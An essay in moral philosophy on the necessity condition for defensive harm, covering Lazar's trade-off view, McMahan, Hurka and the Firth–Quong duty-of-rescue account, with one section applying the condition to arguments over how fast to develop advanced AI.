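# How much a defender must give up to avoid causing harm, and how forgone benefits count in judging risky AI development

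## The necessity condition and why the gentler option has a price

The necessity condition is a rule in the ethics of self-defence and war that permits a person to do harm for a good end only if no acceptable, less harmful option exists. Both criminal law and the law of armed conflict have versions of it. Suppose a man corners a woman in an upstairs room and is about to kill her. She can shoot him dead, or she can jump from the window, which is certain to save her life and break her arm. Almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks she may kill him if shooting is her only way to stay alive. Few think she may kill him if she could walk out through an unlocked door. The case with the window falls somewhere in between. She must jump if that option is "acceptable", and the difficulty is deciding how much she can be required to give up to avoid killing him.

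If the defender kills her attacker, one life is lost and one is saved, so the number of lives saved can't by itself justify the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets out the usual explanation, which is that the attacker has no right against this harm in these circumstances. He is *liable* to it, meaning that inflicting it does not wrong him, he has no claim to compensation, and he may not fight back. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. Some require blame, while others require only moral responsibility for a wrongful threat. Judith Jarvis Thomson required neither, and held that a man blown down a well by the wind can be liable because he is about to crush the person at the bottom. A man who sets out to commit murder is liable on all of these accounts.

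Suppose the bullet might also go through a thin wall and hit a neighbour. He is a *bystander*, someone who has no part in the threat but whom the defensive act may harm. He keeps his right not to be harmed, so the woman needs a different kind of justification for endangering him. Philosophers call this a *lesser-evil justification*, meaning that harming him prevents far greater harm to others. The stock example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The philosopher Jeff McMahan warns in *Proportionate Defense* against taking the label literally, because the harm prevented has to be substantially greater than the harm caused, not just slightly greater.

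*Proportionality* requires that the good achieved be large enough to justify the harm done, compared with doing no harm. If the only way to avoid a vicious pinch is to kill the pincher, one has to put up with the pinch. Proportionality allows much more harm to people who are liable (*narrow* proportionality) than to people who are not (*wide* proportionality). A victim may kill a culpable torturer to stop the torture, even though death is the greater harm. For one example in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, McMahan (2016) stipulates that a soldier may kill one innocent bystander as a side effect of saving five people, but not of saving fewer.

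McMahan judges whether a defensive act is proportionate by comparing it with submission, and whether it is necessary by comparing it with other means of defence, negotiation or retreat. The victim therefore has to submit if every defence is disproportionate, but has another way out if a proportionate defence is unnecessary. In the window case, with nobody behind the wall, shooting is plainly proportionate because the victim's life is at stake and the man is liable to be killed, so the only doubt is whether it is necessary.

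### What the textbook rule assumes

The familiar wording of the necessity condition is "use the least harmful effective means". Everyone in this literature agrees that if a defender could stop a man with equal certainty by killing him or by breaking his leg, without giving anything up either way, she would have to break his leg.

The necessity condition needs more careful wording even before we consider what the defender must sacrifice. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan imagines a victim who can stop her would-be killer either by breaking his arm or in a way that breaks a bystander's finger. She ought to break the arm, though it is the greater injury, because the attacker is liable to be harmed and the bystander is not. The condition should therefore compare *morally weighted harm*, meaning harm multiplied by how much it counts morally. The term comes from Lazar (2012), *Necessity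 in Self-Defense and War*, which also argues that the test should depend on the defender's evidence. For example, shooting an attacker can still satisfy necessity even if a hidden button under the defender's desk would have dropped a barrier between them, provided she could not have been expected to know about it.

A deeper problem is that "effective" treats every option as protecting the defender equally well. Lazar gives a case in which a defender can shoot an attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of surviving, or disarm the attacker and break a rib, with a 0.5 chance. If any chance of success makes an option effective, the defender must disarm the attacker, even if the chance of surviving were only 0.1. That amounts to ignoring the defender's interests. If the gentler option instead counts only when it works at least as well as the harsher one, the defender may kill for any gain in safety,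 however tiny. Ordinary judgment seems to follow neither reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that killing looks necessary when it has a 0.9 chance of working and breaking the attacker's arm has a 0.1 chance, but perhaps not when breaking the arm has a 0.7 chance.

The law of armed conflict contains the same assumption. Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to choose the target that endangers civilians least, but only among targets that offer a similar military advantage. It does not specify how much advantage they should give up to protect civilians.

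Once the options protect unequally, or cost the defender unequally, someone has to put a price on the gentler one, and the rival theories are different ways of setting it. Lazar's own answer is that added protection must justify added harm. Other philosophers start from what the defender owes the attacker as a matter of rescue, and some doubt that an innocent victim owes a murderer even a retreat. (There is a further dispute about whether a victim who kills needlessly wrongs the attacker or merely acts wrongly. Both sides condemn the killing, so the question of price survives either way.)

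### Three kinds of loss

The woman at the window can lose different things by jumping, and they raise different problems.

Suppose the jump saves her only half the time, while the gun works nine times in ten. If she jumps, she accepts *a higher chance that the threat succeeds*. Protection can also be incomplete. In one of McMahan's cases, the victim can prevent her own killing in a way that leaves the attacker free to break both her legs. The broken legs belong under the same heading, because part of the attack still succeeds.

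In the original window case, the jump is sure to work, but she breaks her arm on the pavement. Her broken arm is an *incidental loss*, one that comes from the escape route itself. Such a loss could also be money, property, or the liberty of someone who has to move to another city to get away from a stalker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a milder version, in which a victim on a ledge can either push his attacker off, breaking the attacker's leg, or jump and break his own arm. If he may push, as the entry supposes, this is presumably because harm to the liable attacker counts for less. The window case is harder because there the attacker loses his life.

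Lastly, suppose that someone has put a bounty on the man, payable only if he is dead, and that the woman would spend it on her cousin's operation. If she jumps, she loses the bounty. The bounty is then a *forgone benefit*, a good that the more harmful option would have produced and the gentler one would not produce, or would produce only later. Its loss could be grave for the cousin, but it has nothing to do with saving the woman from the man with the knife. Philosophers dispute whether benefits of this sort may count towards justifying harm at all.

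A forgone benefit is easy to confuse with an opportunity cost. McMahan imagines a state that can either fight a humanitarian war that would save 10,000 people or eradicate a disease that would kill 100,000, but not both. Failing to save the disease victims is an opportunity cost of fighting the war. McMahan leaves such costs out of both proportionality and necessity, though he thinks they might make the war wrong on other grounds. The bounty is the reverse case, because the harmful act itself brings about the good, so McMahan's exclusion leaves open how to count it.

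How the loss of the bounty is classified depends on what one calls the threat. If the threat is the man with the knife, the cousin's illness is a separate matter, and the loss falls under the last heading. If someone insists that the illness is the threat, the bounty becomes a means of defence against it. Giving it up then leaves the cousin less protected, so the same loss falls under the first heading.

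### The same question about AI

People who argue for building advanced AI quickly often claim that doing so is necessary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that going without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is also risky, because 170,000 people would go on dying every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity would stay exposed to dangers from other technologies. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records five speakers who argue that superintelligent AI could remove threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, hopes for cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also says that not building AI could place it in the hands of authoritarian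 powers, but that building it too fast is reckless.

The harm on the other side is a possible catastrophe caused by AI itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticises the race to build human-level AI first, calls a risk catastrophic if it is a chance of at least 100 million deaths or a comparably bad outcome. The gentler option is to develop AI more slowly or more narrowly, by building advanced AI later or in stages, or by building systems limited to particular tasks.

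| | The window case | The AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | The woman | A developer, or a government that lets it proceed |
| Those defended | The same woman | People whom disease, ageing, pandemics or war would otherwise kill |
| Threat | The man with the knife | Those dangers, and sometimes a rival state |
| More harmful option | Shooting | Fast development |
| Gentler option | Jumping | Slower or narrower development |
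| People harmed | The attacker, perhaps the neighbour | Possibly everyone |
| Price of the gentler option | A broken arm | Later cures, slower growth, longer exposure to other dangers |

All three kinds of loss can appear in the last row. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the first: delay could leave humanity exposed for longer to risks from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. The paper concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity's survival if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and tends to raise it if not. A developer's lost revenue looks like an incidental loss, and faster economic growth is most naturally a forgone benefit. Medical losses are more contentious. If a patient dies in 2034 of a cancer that faster development would have cured in 2033, then on Bostrom's description a threat was not stopped.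 Someone who thinks of AI developers as making a useful but dangerous product will say that a benefit arrived too late.

The comparison with self-defence is imperfect in several ways. There is usually no attacker. Nobody is liable for ageing, so narrow proportionality does not apply, and the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill are bystanders, like the neighbour behind the wall. Endangering them without their agreement would need a lesser-evil justification. A rival state is more like an attacker, though its citizens would mostly be bystanders too. The presence of a rival also complicates the developer's role as defender. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing raises catastrophic risk, because racers put risk mitigation second to getting there first. A rough parallel in the ethics of self-defence is the victim who destroys his own Taser and then has only a gun left. According to the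 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he probably fails the necessity test if he destroys the Taser deliberately.

A second oddity is that the people endangered and the people saved are largely the same. McMahan suggests that benefits equal to the harm may be enough to offset it when they go to the people harmed, but must be substantially greater when they go to others. The AI case doesn't fit neatly into either category, because people who face the same catastrophe stand to gain different amounts. An 80-year-old with heart disease, for example, has much more to gain from an early cure than a healthy child does. Bostrom likens developing superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease choosing risky surgery, but that patient chooses a risk that she alone bears, whereas a developer also takes the risk on behalf of everyone else.

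The gentler option is also less well defined than a jump from a window. It comes in many sizes:

- Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near a precipice slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.
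- Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk.
- Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the AI Futures Project, holds that very small risk requires many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

The necessity condition compares options in pairs, so fast development could pass the test against one alternative and fail it against another. People also apply this test to advocates of delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) responds to the objection that a less burdensome plan would be enough by arguing that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially and still be insufficient.

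An option must also be available before anyone can be obliged to take it. The woman can jump whatever anyone else does, but no single company can slow the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This combines two objections that the necessity condition separates: that the option does not exist, and that it would sacrifice too much. Lifland disputes both, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. No one can attach a 0.9 or a 0.5 to these choices with much confidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the field cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous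 capabilities. If Lazar is right that necessity depends on the evidence available to the defender, the test still applies to AI despite this uncertainty, but two reasonable people could apply it and reach opposite conclusions.

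## The view that added harm must be justified by added protection

Lazar's rule is that added protection must justify added harm. The case for it is that the simpler rules people tend to think of first fail when a defender has two unequal ways of stopping an attacker.

### Why the simpler rules fail

The simplest rule holds that a harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm. Lazar first revises this rule to refer to morally weighted harm and the defender's evidence. The hidden button under the desk is one reason to include evidence. Another is that a defender who can shoot an attacker dead could almost always disable him without killing him by shooting at some other spot and angle, but she doesn't know which. If unknown options like that counted, lethal self-defence would hardly ever be necessary, which Lazar calls "a very short route to pacifism".

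Under the amended rule, a harm is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence could not avert the threat while risking a smaller amount of morally weighted harm. The rule still counts any option that might work, so the defender who has a 0.9 chance of stopping her attacker by shooting him and a 0.5 chance by disarming him must disarm him.

One possible fix is to consider only gentler options that are likely enough to succeed. Any fixed threshold for success would be arbitrary, so Lazar tries basing it on proportionality. The defender may first pick the most effective proportionate option, and then must look for a less harmful one that works at least as well. This allows her to shoot, because killing a would-be murderer to save her own life is proportionate and disarming him is much less likely to work.

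If the chance of disarming him rises to 0.85, though, she may still shoot, because no gentler option matches the 0.9 chance that shooting offers. An extra 0.05 is then enough to justify killing a man rather than breaking his rib. Lazar agrees that an attacker's interests count for less than his victim's, but under this rule they count for nothing whenever any safety is at stake. The same problem arises for bystanders. Suppose the attacker threatens two people, and will grab a passer-by as a human shield if the defender shoots. Saving two lives might make the risk to the passer-by proportionate, and the rule would then permit the shot for even the slightest advantage in effectiveness.

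The law of armed conflict compares targets that offer a "similar" advantage, rather than an equal one, but the same problem arises just beyond any boundary one draws for "similar". Lazar imagines a commander whose task is to kill twenty elite fighters in an apartment block that also houses fifty civilians. Artillery would very probably succeed, but it would kill many of the civilians. Snipers would endanger no civilians, but a few of the fighters would escape. If those escapes make the two advantages dissimilar, Article 57(3) does not require the commander to use snipers, however many civilians that would spare, as long as the shelling is proportionate.

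In Lazar's last variation, disarming the attacker is exactly as likely to work as shooting him, but the defender will break her arm doing it. As in the window case, every rule so far would oblige her to disarm him, however badly she got hurt, because all of them ignore the harm she would suffer. We still have to decide whether avoiding a broken arm is important enough to justify killing a man instead of breaking his rib.

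Lazar concludes that no threshold works and that the defender has to weigh harm against protection directly. Under the final definition, a defensive harm is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared in turn with each gentler option the defender has, the added protection justifies the added morally weighted harm. "Protection" means a reduction in the harm that the threat's prospective victims can expect to suffer.

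### What goes into the numbers

Lazar writes each option as a pair of figures, the morally weighted harm it risks inflicting followed by the morally weighted harm it averts.

| | Gentler option | Harsher option | Extra harm inflicted | Extra harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | [10, 10] | [11, 10] | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice | [10, 10] | [15, 14] | 5 | 4 |

In the first choice, the harsher option inflicts one more unit of harm and achieves nothing by it, so it is unnecessary in the everyday sense. In the second, the harsher option protects people better, but it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more. Lazar rejects it because one of the five is superfluous. Harsher option 1 passes against gentler option 2 only if H₁ − H₂ ≤ P₁ − P₂, where H is harm inflicted and P is harm averted.

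The view trades harm for protection one for one only after weighting both, so it is neither too strict about harming attackers nor too lax about harming bystanders. The weighted harm reflects how serious and how likely the harm is, the discount on harm to a liable attacker, and bystanders' stronger moral protection against being harmed. The weighted protection reflects the gravity of the threat, the chance of stopping it, and any injury the defender suffers from her own defence. Doubt about the situation also affects the weights. If the attack might turn out to be justified, harm to the attacker counts for more and averting his attack counts for less. Requiring the benefit to be "substantially greater" after applying all these weights would count the same consideration twice.

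Figures make the earlier cases easier to compare, though Lazar points out that nobody has such precise ones in practice. If we count the defender's death as 100 units and ignore the broken rib, shooting with a 0.9 chance of saving her averts 40 more units of expected harm than disarming with a 0.5 chance. Shooting then passes if the attacker's death weighs 40 units or less. If disarming has a 0.85 chance, the gain is only 5 units, so his death would have to weigh no more than a twentieth of hers. If the chances are equal but disarming him would break her arm, his death would have to weigh no more than the broken arm.

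### More than one option can pass

Lazar gives the defender a samurai sword as well. She can now disarm the attacker, behead him, shoot him or do nothing. Shooting him is the most likely to work, and disarming him is as likely to work as beheading him. The figures below are invented, but they fit Lazar's description.

| Option | Harm inflicted | Harm averted | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
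| Disarm | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Behead | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Shoot | 40 | 90 | 50 |

Beheading fails because it does 30 more units of harm than disarming and protects her no better. Shooting passes because it does 30 more than disarming but averts 40 more. Disarming also passes, because the only less harmful option is to do nothing. So a defender who dislikes killing may disarm the man instead and accept the greater risk. Oddly, if disarming were impossible, beheading would pass too, even though it does as much harm as shooting and protects her less. The test limits the harm she may do but doesn't require her to choose the most effective defense.

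Of the options in the table above, Thomas Hurka's account would permit only shooting. *Proportionality and Necessity* (Hurka 2008) treats necessity as proportionality applied comparatively. One subtracts a war's relevant harms from its relevant benefits, does the same for each alternative, and permits the war only if its balance is better than any other. Alternatives can also cause harm, as when failed diplomacy gives an aggressor time to arm and makes the eventual war bloodier. Lazar and Hurka do the same subtraction, but Lazar compares an option only with gentler ones, whereas Hurka compares it with all the others.

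Which standard is better may depend on who bears the extra risk. McMahan thinks a victim may stop her would-be killer in a way that lets him break both her legs, even if killing him would also be permissible. But he suspects a third party with a duty to defend her may not make that choice for her, at least when both options would burden the third party equally. Hurka writes about states, which take risks on behalf of other people, and the stricter standard looks more natural for them than for a woman defending herself.

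The available options also depend on who is choosing. In another of Lazar's cases, three people each face an attacker. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. If none of them can count on the others, each killing may pass the test on its own, yet three people die needlessly. Lazar holds that people who act jointly must pass the test as a group and have a stronger duty to coordinate than strangers do. *Necessity and Other-Defence* extends the comparison to anyone able and willing to stop the same attacker. If a rescuer is going to stop the attacker by mildly injuring him, and the victim can know that help is coming, she may not kill him. AI companies that cannot slow the whole field alone are in a position similar to that of the three defenders. But competitors probably do not act jointly in Lazar's sense, which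 requires each to intend to play a part in a shared plan.

### Necessity and proportionality

On Lazar's account, a necessary harm is normally also proportionate. Doing nothing is usually an option, and it scores [0, 0] because it neither inflicts nor averts harm. To count as necessary, a harmful option must be justified compared with doing nothing, so it must avert at least as much weighted harm as it inflicts, which is what proportionality requires.

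Lazar's definition of necessity departs from how people often talk. Hurka says that a war can be the only way to achieve certain goods, and so a last resort, yet still be disproportionate. Uniacke cites *Dudley and Stephens*, the English case of 1884 in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court denied that the killing was the lesser evil. In ordinary speech the killing was necessary but wrong, whereas under Lazar's definition it was never necessary, because leaving the boy alone was also an option. The difference matters little in substance, since a disproportionate act is forbidden either way.

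When a defender cannot avoid doing harm, an act can pass the necessity test and still be disproportionate. Lazar imagines a defender who is standing with his foot on a pressure pad while an attacker is about to break his wrist. If the defender keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker. If he lifts it, another dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is less harmful and so passes the necessity test, but a year in hospital is too much harm to inflict to save a wrist. Lazar thinks the defender should lift his foot as the lesser evil, but denies that this is justified self-defence.

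Lazar argues that the link would return if the man could also press harder and give the attacker only a headache, with a good chance of saving the wrist, because one proportionate option is enough. The proof assumes that the disproportionate option is the more harmful one. Suppose instead that the only choices were [5, 4] and [10, 12]. The first is disproportionate, yet it passes because there is no less harmful option to compare it with. This exception is narrow, and it never arises when the defender can do nothing.

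Uniacke's more general objection is to Uwe Steinhoff's proposal to merge the necessity of war into proportionality. Suppose children are suffering from the heat in a locked car, and a rescuer could smash the window with someone's valuable antique war club or try a screwdriver. Deciding whether the screwdriver would break toughened glass in time is mainly a matter of prediction, while deciding whether rescuing the children is worth a damaged club requires a judgement of value. Uniacke thinks necessity is mostly about prediction, and that merging the two conditions blurs the questions a person has to ask before acting.

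That fairly describes many real disputes, and it is a useful warning about tables like the ones above, which combine a factual guess and a moral weight in one number. But it doesn't resolve the hard cases. Once everyone agrees that disarming works 85 times in 100 and shooting works 90 times, no further prediction will settle whether the defender may kill for the extra five percentage points. Uniacke accepts that calling an option too risky is partly a value judgment, and Lazar is trying to isolate that part.

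### Whether the test gives any guidance

The most common worry about Lazar's definition is that it doesn't specify how much weight to give harm and protection. Two people could accept it, agree on every fact about the woman at the window, and still disagree about whether she must jump, because one gives the attacker's death ten times as much weight as the other does. To apply the definition, they must decide whether the protection justifies the harm, which is what they were already arguing about.

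Some choices can be settled without exact weights. If two options protect equally well, the defender must take the one with less weighted harm. In other cases the answer is the same across a wide range of weights, as in two of McMahan's examples. In the first, soldiers can save 100 civilians for certain while killing one bystander, or have an 80 per cent chance of saving them while killing none. The first option saves 20 more people in expectation, so McMahan thinks the harm it causes is not unnecessary. In the second example, the soldiers can kill ten culpable attackers, with a 99 per cent chance of saving the 100 civilians, or save the civilians for certain by a method that spares the attackers but kills two bystanders. McMahan prefers to kill the attackers. The other method would kill two bystanders to save just one more civilian in expectation, and its only other advantage is that it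 spares ten people who are liable to be killed.

McMahan reached this "trade-off" reading of necessity independently of Lazar. He once treated it as an extra principle alongside the traditional one, but later decided that this was a mistake. His main contribution to the problem of weights is a method for turning a question about necessity into one about proportionality. One sets aside the option of submitting, treats the gentler defence as the default, and asks whether the greater harm would be a proportionate way of avoiding the harm the victim would still face under that default. Suppose a victim can either kill her would-be murderer or incapacitate him but suffer a painful bruise. She would be killing him only to avoid a bruise, which is plainly disproportionate, so she must accept the bruise. If the gentler option leaves him able to break both her legs, McMahan says that we should ask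 whether she may save her legs by killing a man who is trying to murder her. If she may, killing him is necessary. The method doesn't supply weights, but it replaces an unfamiliar question with one that people already have views about.

McMahan raises an objection to his own method. Option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because something may matter in the last comparison that was irrelevant in the others. Eliminating options pair by pair could then discard the wrong one. This can't happen if each option has a single fixed pair of numbers, so the objection amounts to doubting that such numbers exist. McMahan replies that the problem probably affects every method of ranking defensive options.

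Ordinary judgements about cases also limit the weights, and the limits do not obviously fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender may kill an attacker for a 0.9 chance of saving her own life if breaking the attacker's arm would give her only a 0.1 chance, but perhaps not if it would give her a 0.7 chance. If the defender's death weighs 100 and the broken arm is ignored, these verdicts put the weight of the attacker's death somewhere between 20 and 80. The same entry reports that many people think a lone victim may kill a large number of culpable attackers to save her life. If she may kill ten, and their deaths simply add up, each can weigh no more than 10. But a weight of 10 would also permit killing in the 0.7 case.

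There are a few possible replies. One is to revise the judgment about the 0.7 case, which the entry offers only tentatively. Another is to follow Frances Kamm, who compares the victim's loss with the harm to each wrongdoer separately and never adds the deaths together. A third is to accept McMahan's view that a person is not liable to be killed at all when there is a morally better way to stop him, so his death is heavily discounted only when the defender has no better option. The third reply creates a problem for Lazar, because the weights used in the necessity test would then depend partly on its result.

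Hurka accepts that judgements of necessity will never be precise, but thinks this matters less than it seems to. Some cases are clear, and where people disagree one can often find out why. They may disagree, for example, about how much the deaths of enemy conscripts count, which is a question of principle they can argue about. Lazar considers a more practical worry, that unscrupulous people will exploit an open-ended test to excuse whatever they want to do. He replies that a sharp rule still involves weighing. Article 57(3), for instance, imposes on everyone one view of how much military advantage is worth in civilian lives. He would rather have people defend their weights openly. This is a convincing defence of the definition's structure, but most of the objection still holds, because the definition identifies what has to be compared without settling how much a defender must give up to cause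 less harm.

### Whether the test asks too much of victims

If the attacker's death weighs 10 and a broken arm weighs 3, the woman at the window must jump. Some will find that reasonable, and others will find it outrageous that she should have to break a bone to spare a man who is trying to murder her. More awkwardly, the test sets no upper limit on what she can be required to bear, and it seems perverse that she should owe more because more people are trying to kill her. If five such men attacked her and their deaths added up to 50, she would have to accept an injury half as bad as dying rather than kill them all.

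Part of the reply is that harm to a culpable attacker can be discounted as steeply as the moral facts warrant. Lazar notes that an ordinary victim of an unprovoked attack can be fairly sure that the attack is unjustified and that her attacker's interests count for less, so a modest gain in safety can justify a good deal of extra harm. The victim may also choose the most effective option that passes the test. Kamm's one-at-a-time comparison would deal with the case of five attackers. But even with a single attacker, the view sets no limit on what the victim must sacrifice unless one is added. Jonathan Quong limits her sacrifice to what she would owe the attacker as a matter of rescue, and Steinhoff defends a much weaker necessity test. McMahan's trade-offs don't settle the matter, because he frames them "leaving aside considerations of cost to the agent", and that cost is what is in dispute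 in the window case.

Lazar finds his own standard too demanding for war. Soldiers rarely know whether their war is justified or whether a particular enemy is liable to be killed, and one enemy's death usually contributes little to victory, so the standard is harder to meet. He concludes that the standard suited to individual self-defence would make killing in war implausibly hard to justify, and he prefers a more permissive one for war. A pacifist could accept the same argument but keep the standard and reject war.

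### Gains that have nothing to do with the threat

The second figure in each pair includes only the harm the threat would do and injuries caused by the defence itself. The woman's broken arm therefore counts, but the bounty does not, because the man with the knife is not threatening her cousin. Likewise, earlier cures from fast AI development count if the threat is disease, but not if it is a rival state.

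Lazar's definition is less clear when the unrelated gain goes to the victim herself. Joseph and Pummer (2023), in *Rescue and Necessity*, describe a case in which Albert is trying to sever Betty's arm while an unrelated runaway trolley is about to sever her legs. One button stops Albert by severing his finger, but lets the trolley sever her legs. Another stops him by severing his arm and, separately, moves her out of the trolley's path. Lazar's definition refers to reduced harm to the threat's prospective victims, and Betty is one of them, so read literally, it might count saving her legs in favour of the second button. Joseph and Pummer think pressing that button would be wrong because, although Albert has lost his right against harm that stops his own attack, he keeps a stringent right against additional harm inflicted to avert a danger he is not responsible for. If they are right, the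 second figure should cover only harm from the threat or from defending against it, which also fits how Lazar uses it in his examples.

A benefit that looks unrelated to the threat can still depend on it. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Valerie is on her way to save Billy's life when Amanda attacks her. Amanda would only break Valerie's finger, but that would prevent the rescue. Billy's survival plausibly increases the harm Valerie may do to Amanda, although it is unclear by how much. Unlike the cousin, Billy would die because of the attack, so a defender of Lazar's test could count him among the attack's prospective victims without changing the definition.

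Some philosophers would widen the comparison in a different way. Suppose a defender can save Alice, by killing her attacker, or Vicky, by making a noise that scares hers away, but doesn't have time to do both. On the standard view these are separate aims, and killing is necessary for saving Alice. Hurka likewise denies that aid to Africa was a relevant alternative to the Gulf War of 1991, and he also excludes some kinds of benefit, such as an economic boom, from the justification of war. Kieran Oberman and Helen Frowe doubt that necessity should be judged separately for each aim, since the defender could save a life without killing anyone. Their proposal gives the defender additional, gentler alternatives to consider, but it does not by itself allow her to count the bounty as a reason for killing.

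## The view that the sacrifice is a duty of rescue with a limit

Lazar's test sets no fixed limit on what the woman at the window can owe her attacker. Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong proposed one in *Necessity, Moral Liability, and Defensive Harm* (2012), and Quong developed the account in chapter 5 of *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020). They start from the idea that everyone has a right to be rescued from serious harm by anyone who can do it with a moderate sacrifice. A murderer keeps this right even while committing murder. The woman must therefore spare her attacker unless that would require more than a moderate sacrifice, in which case she may shoot him.

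### How the account works

Most people accept that wrongdoers have some claim to help. Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, criticises the account but agrees that convicted murderers have a right to be rescued from a prison fire if the burden on rescuers is reasonable. She also agrees that a victim who incapacitates her attacker by shooting him in the chest must call an ambulance if he will otherwise die. Quong argues that nobody can forfeit this right, because respecting it is a small burden on other people and a great benefit, by comparison, to the person in danger.

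Quong then uses the right to define necessity. A defensive harm is necessary if inflicting it is consistent with the duty of rescue that everyone, including the defender, owes the attacker. Joseph and Pummer explain the idea with two grenades. A large one would blow off the attacker's arms and legs, a small one would blow off only his left arm, and either would stop him. A defender who launches the large grenade fails to save three of his limbs, although she could have saved them without any sacrifice. The duty of rescue applies to the difference between the two harms.

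On this view, when shooting is only five percentage points more likely to work than disarming, we ask whether a passer-by would have to accept an extra one-in-twenty chance of dying to save someone, rather than how much the attacker's death weighs. That seems far more than a moderate sacrifice, so the defender may shoot. The window case is closer. Some people will think a rescuer must accept a broken arm to pull a drowning man out of a lake, since arms heal, and others will call that heroic.

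"Moderate" is still vague, but rescue is a more familiar subject, and people can consult their views about it before they think about attackers. The account may still not entirely avoid the problem of the five attackers. If a rescuer must do more for five drowning swimmers than for one, the woman would again owe more because more men are trying to kill her, unless the limit stays the same however many people she could save.

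Firth and Quong also wanted to explain why needless harm wrongs the attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gunman who chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, not knowing that the victim has a parachute. If the gunman is not liable to lethal harm, because the victim could jump, it seems he may fight back when the victim shoots at him instead. If he is liable, he seems to have no complaint about being shot. Firth and Quong reply that he is partly liable. He has forfeited his ordinary right against defensive harm but keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could easily avoid causing.

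One objection in Uwe Steinhoff's *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm* is that unnecessary harm is never defensive, so nobody can be liable to unnecessary defensive harm. This is hard to reconcile with the grenade example, because the large grenade does stop the attack.

Partial liability might also limit how far the gunman may fight back. Helen Frowe suggested to Fabre, on Quong's behalf, that someone who breaches a duty that required only a small sacrifice is liable only to a small amount of force. Fabre finds this ad hoc, because whether the gunman may kill his victim in return would depend on whether we described the victim's shot as a failure to rescue or as a killing.

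### Attack and Drowning

One worry about this view is that we normally have to sacrifice more to avoid killing people than to save them. A man who may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger might still have to lose it rather than kill one. If the necessity condition is a restriction on killing, it seems a defender must give up more than a rescuer would have to.

Quong answers with two cases. In *Attack*, Albert wrongfully attacks Betty, who can either kill him at no cost to herself or jump to safety at cost C. In *Drowning*, as Fabre describes it, Albert falls into a lake while attacking Betty and will drown unless she pulls him out. Joseph and Pummer alter *Drowning* to make it more like *Attack*. If Betty does nothing, Albert will step onto a faulty bridge, fall into the lake and drown before he reaches her. If she jumps into an alcove, at cost C, he will withdraw before he gets to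 the bridge.

Quong doubts that Betty must make a greater sacrifice in Attack than in Drowning, and Joseph and Pummer agree. Killing is usually harder to justify than letting someone die because the person has a right not to be killed. Albert has lost that right against proportionate self-defence, so in both cases he has only his right to be rescued. A bystander still has both rights, so Betty may have to sacrifice much more to avoid harming one.

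The pair of cases supports the account, especially in the altered version, where the attack is still going on in both cases and Albert's death ends it. But the pair shows only that the two costs are equal, which someone could accept while thinking Betty owed Albert nothing in either case.

### Whether sparing someone is a kind of rescue

Fabre first objects that Betty would harm Albert by killing him, and that calling this a failure to rescue him strains ordinary language. Quong anticipates this objection and argues that a duty to protect someone can give rise to a duty not to harm them. He imagines a bodyguard who has agreed to protect a client even if this requires a great sacrifice. A runaway trolley is about to hit the bodyguard, who could divert it towards the client. Quong thinks that the bodyguard would be permitted to divert it if there were no contract, but that his duty to protect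 the client rules this out.

Fabre replies that the contract gives the bodyguard both a stronger duty to protect the client and a stronger duty not to harm him, and that neither duty is the basis of the other. She compares this to choosing to bring up a child. A parent has a special duty to protect the child and also does a greater wrong than a stranger would by hitting the child, and both facts come from the decision to be a parent. The bodyguard example also relies on the claim, which Fabre notes is controversial, that without a contract a person may save himself by diverting a trolley into someone innocent.

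She then argues that the view is incoherent. Albert has supposedly forfeited his right that Betty not kill him. But if rescuing him just means not killing him, his right to be rescued is a right that she not kill him, so he both has that right and lacks it. Quong's idea of partial forfeiture seems to answer this objection. A person can lose one claim to something and keep another, as when a lender cancels one debt but is still owed the same sum under a different one. Partial forfeiture does less to answer the complaint about language.

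In the 2012 paper, Firth and Quong avoided that complaint by arguing that people have two humanitarian claims, one to aid and one to protection from avoidable serious harm. Fabre thinks this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether attackers forfeit the claim against avoidable harm.

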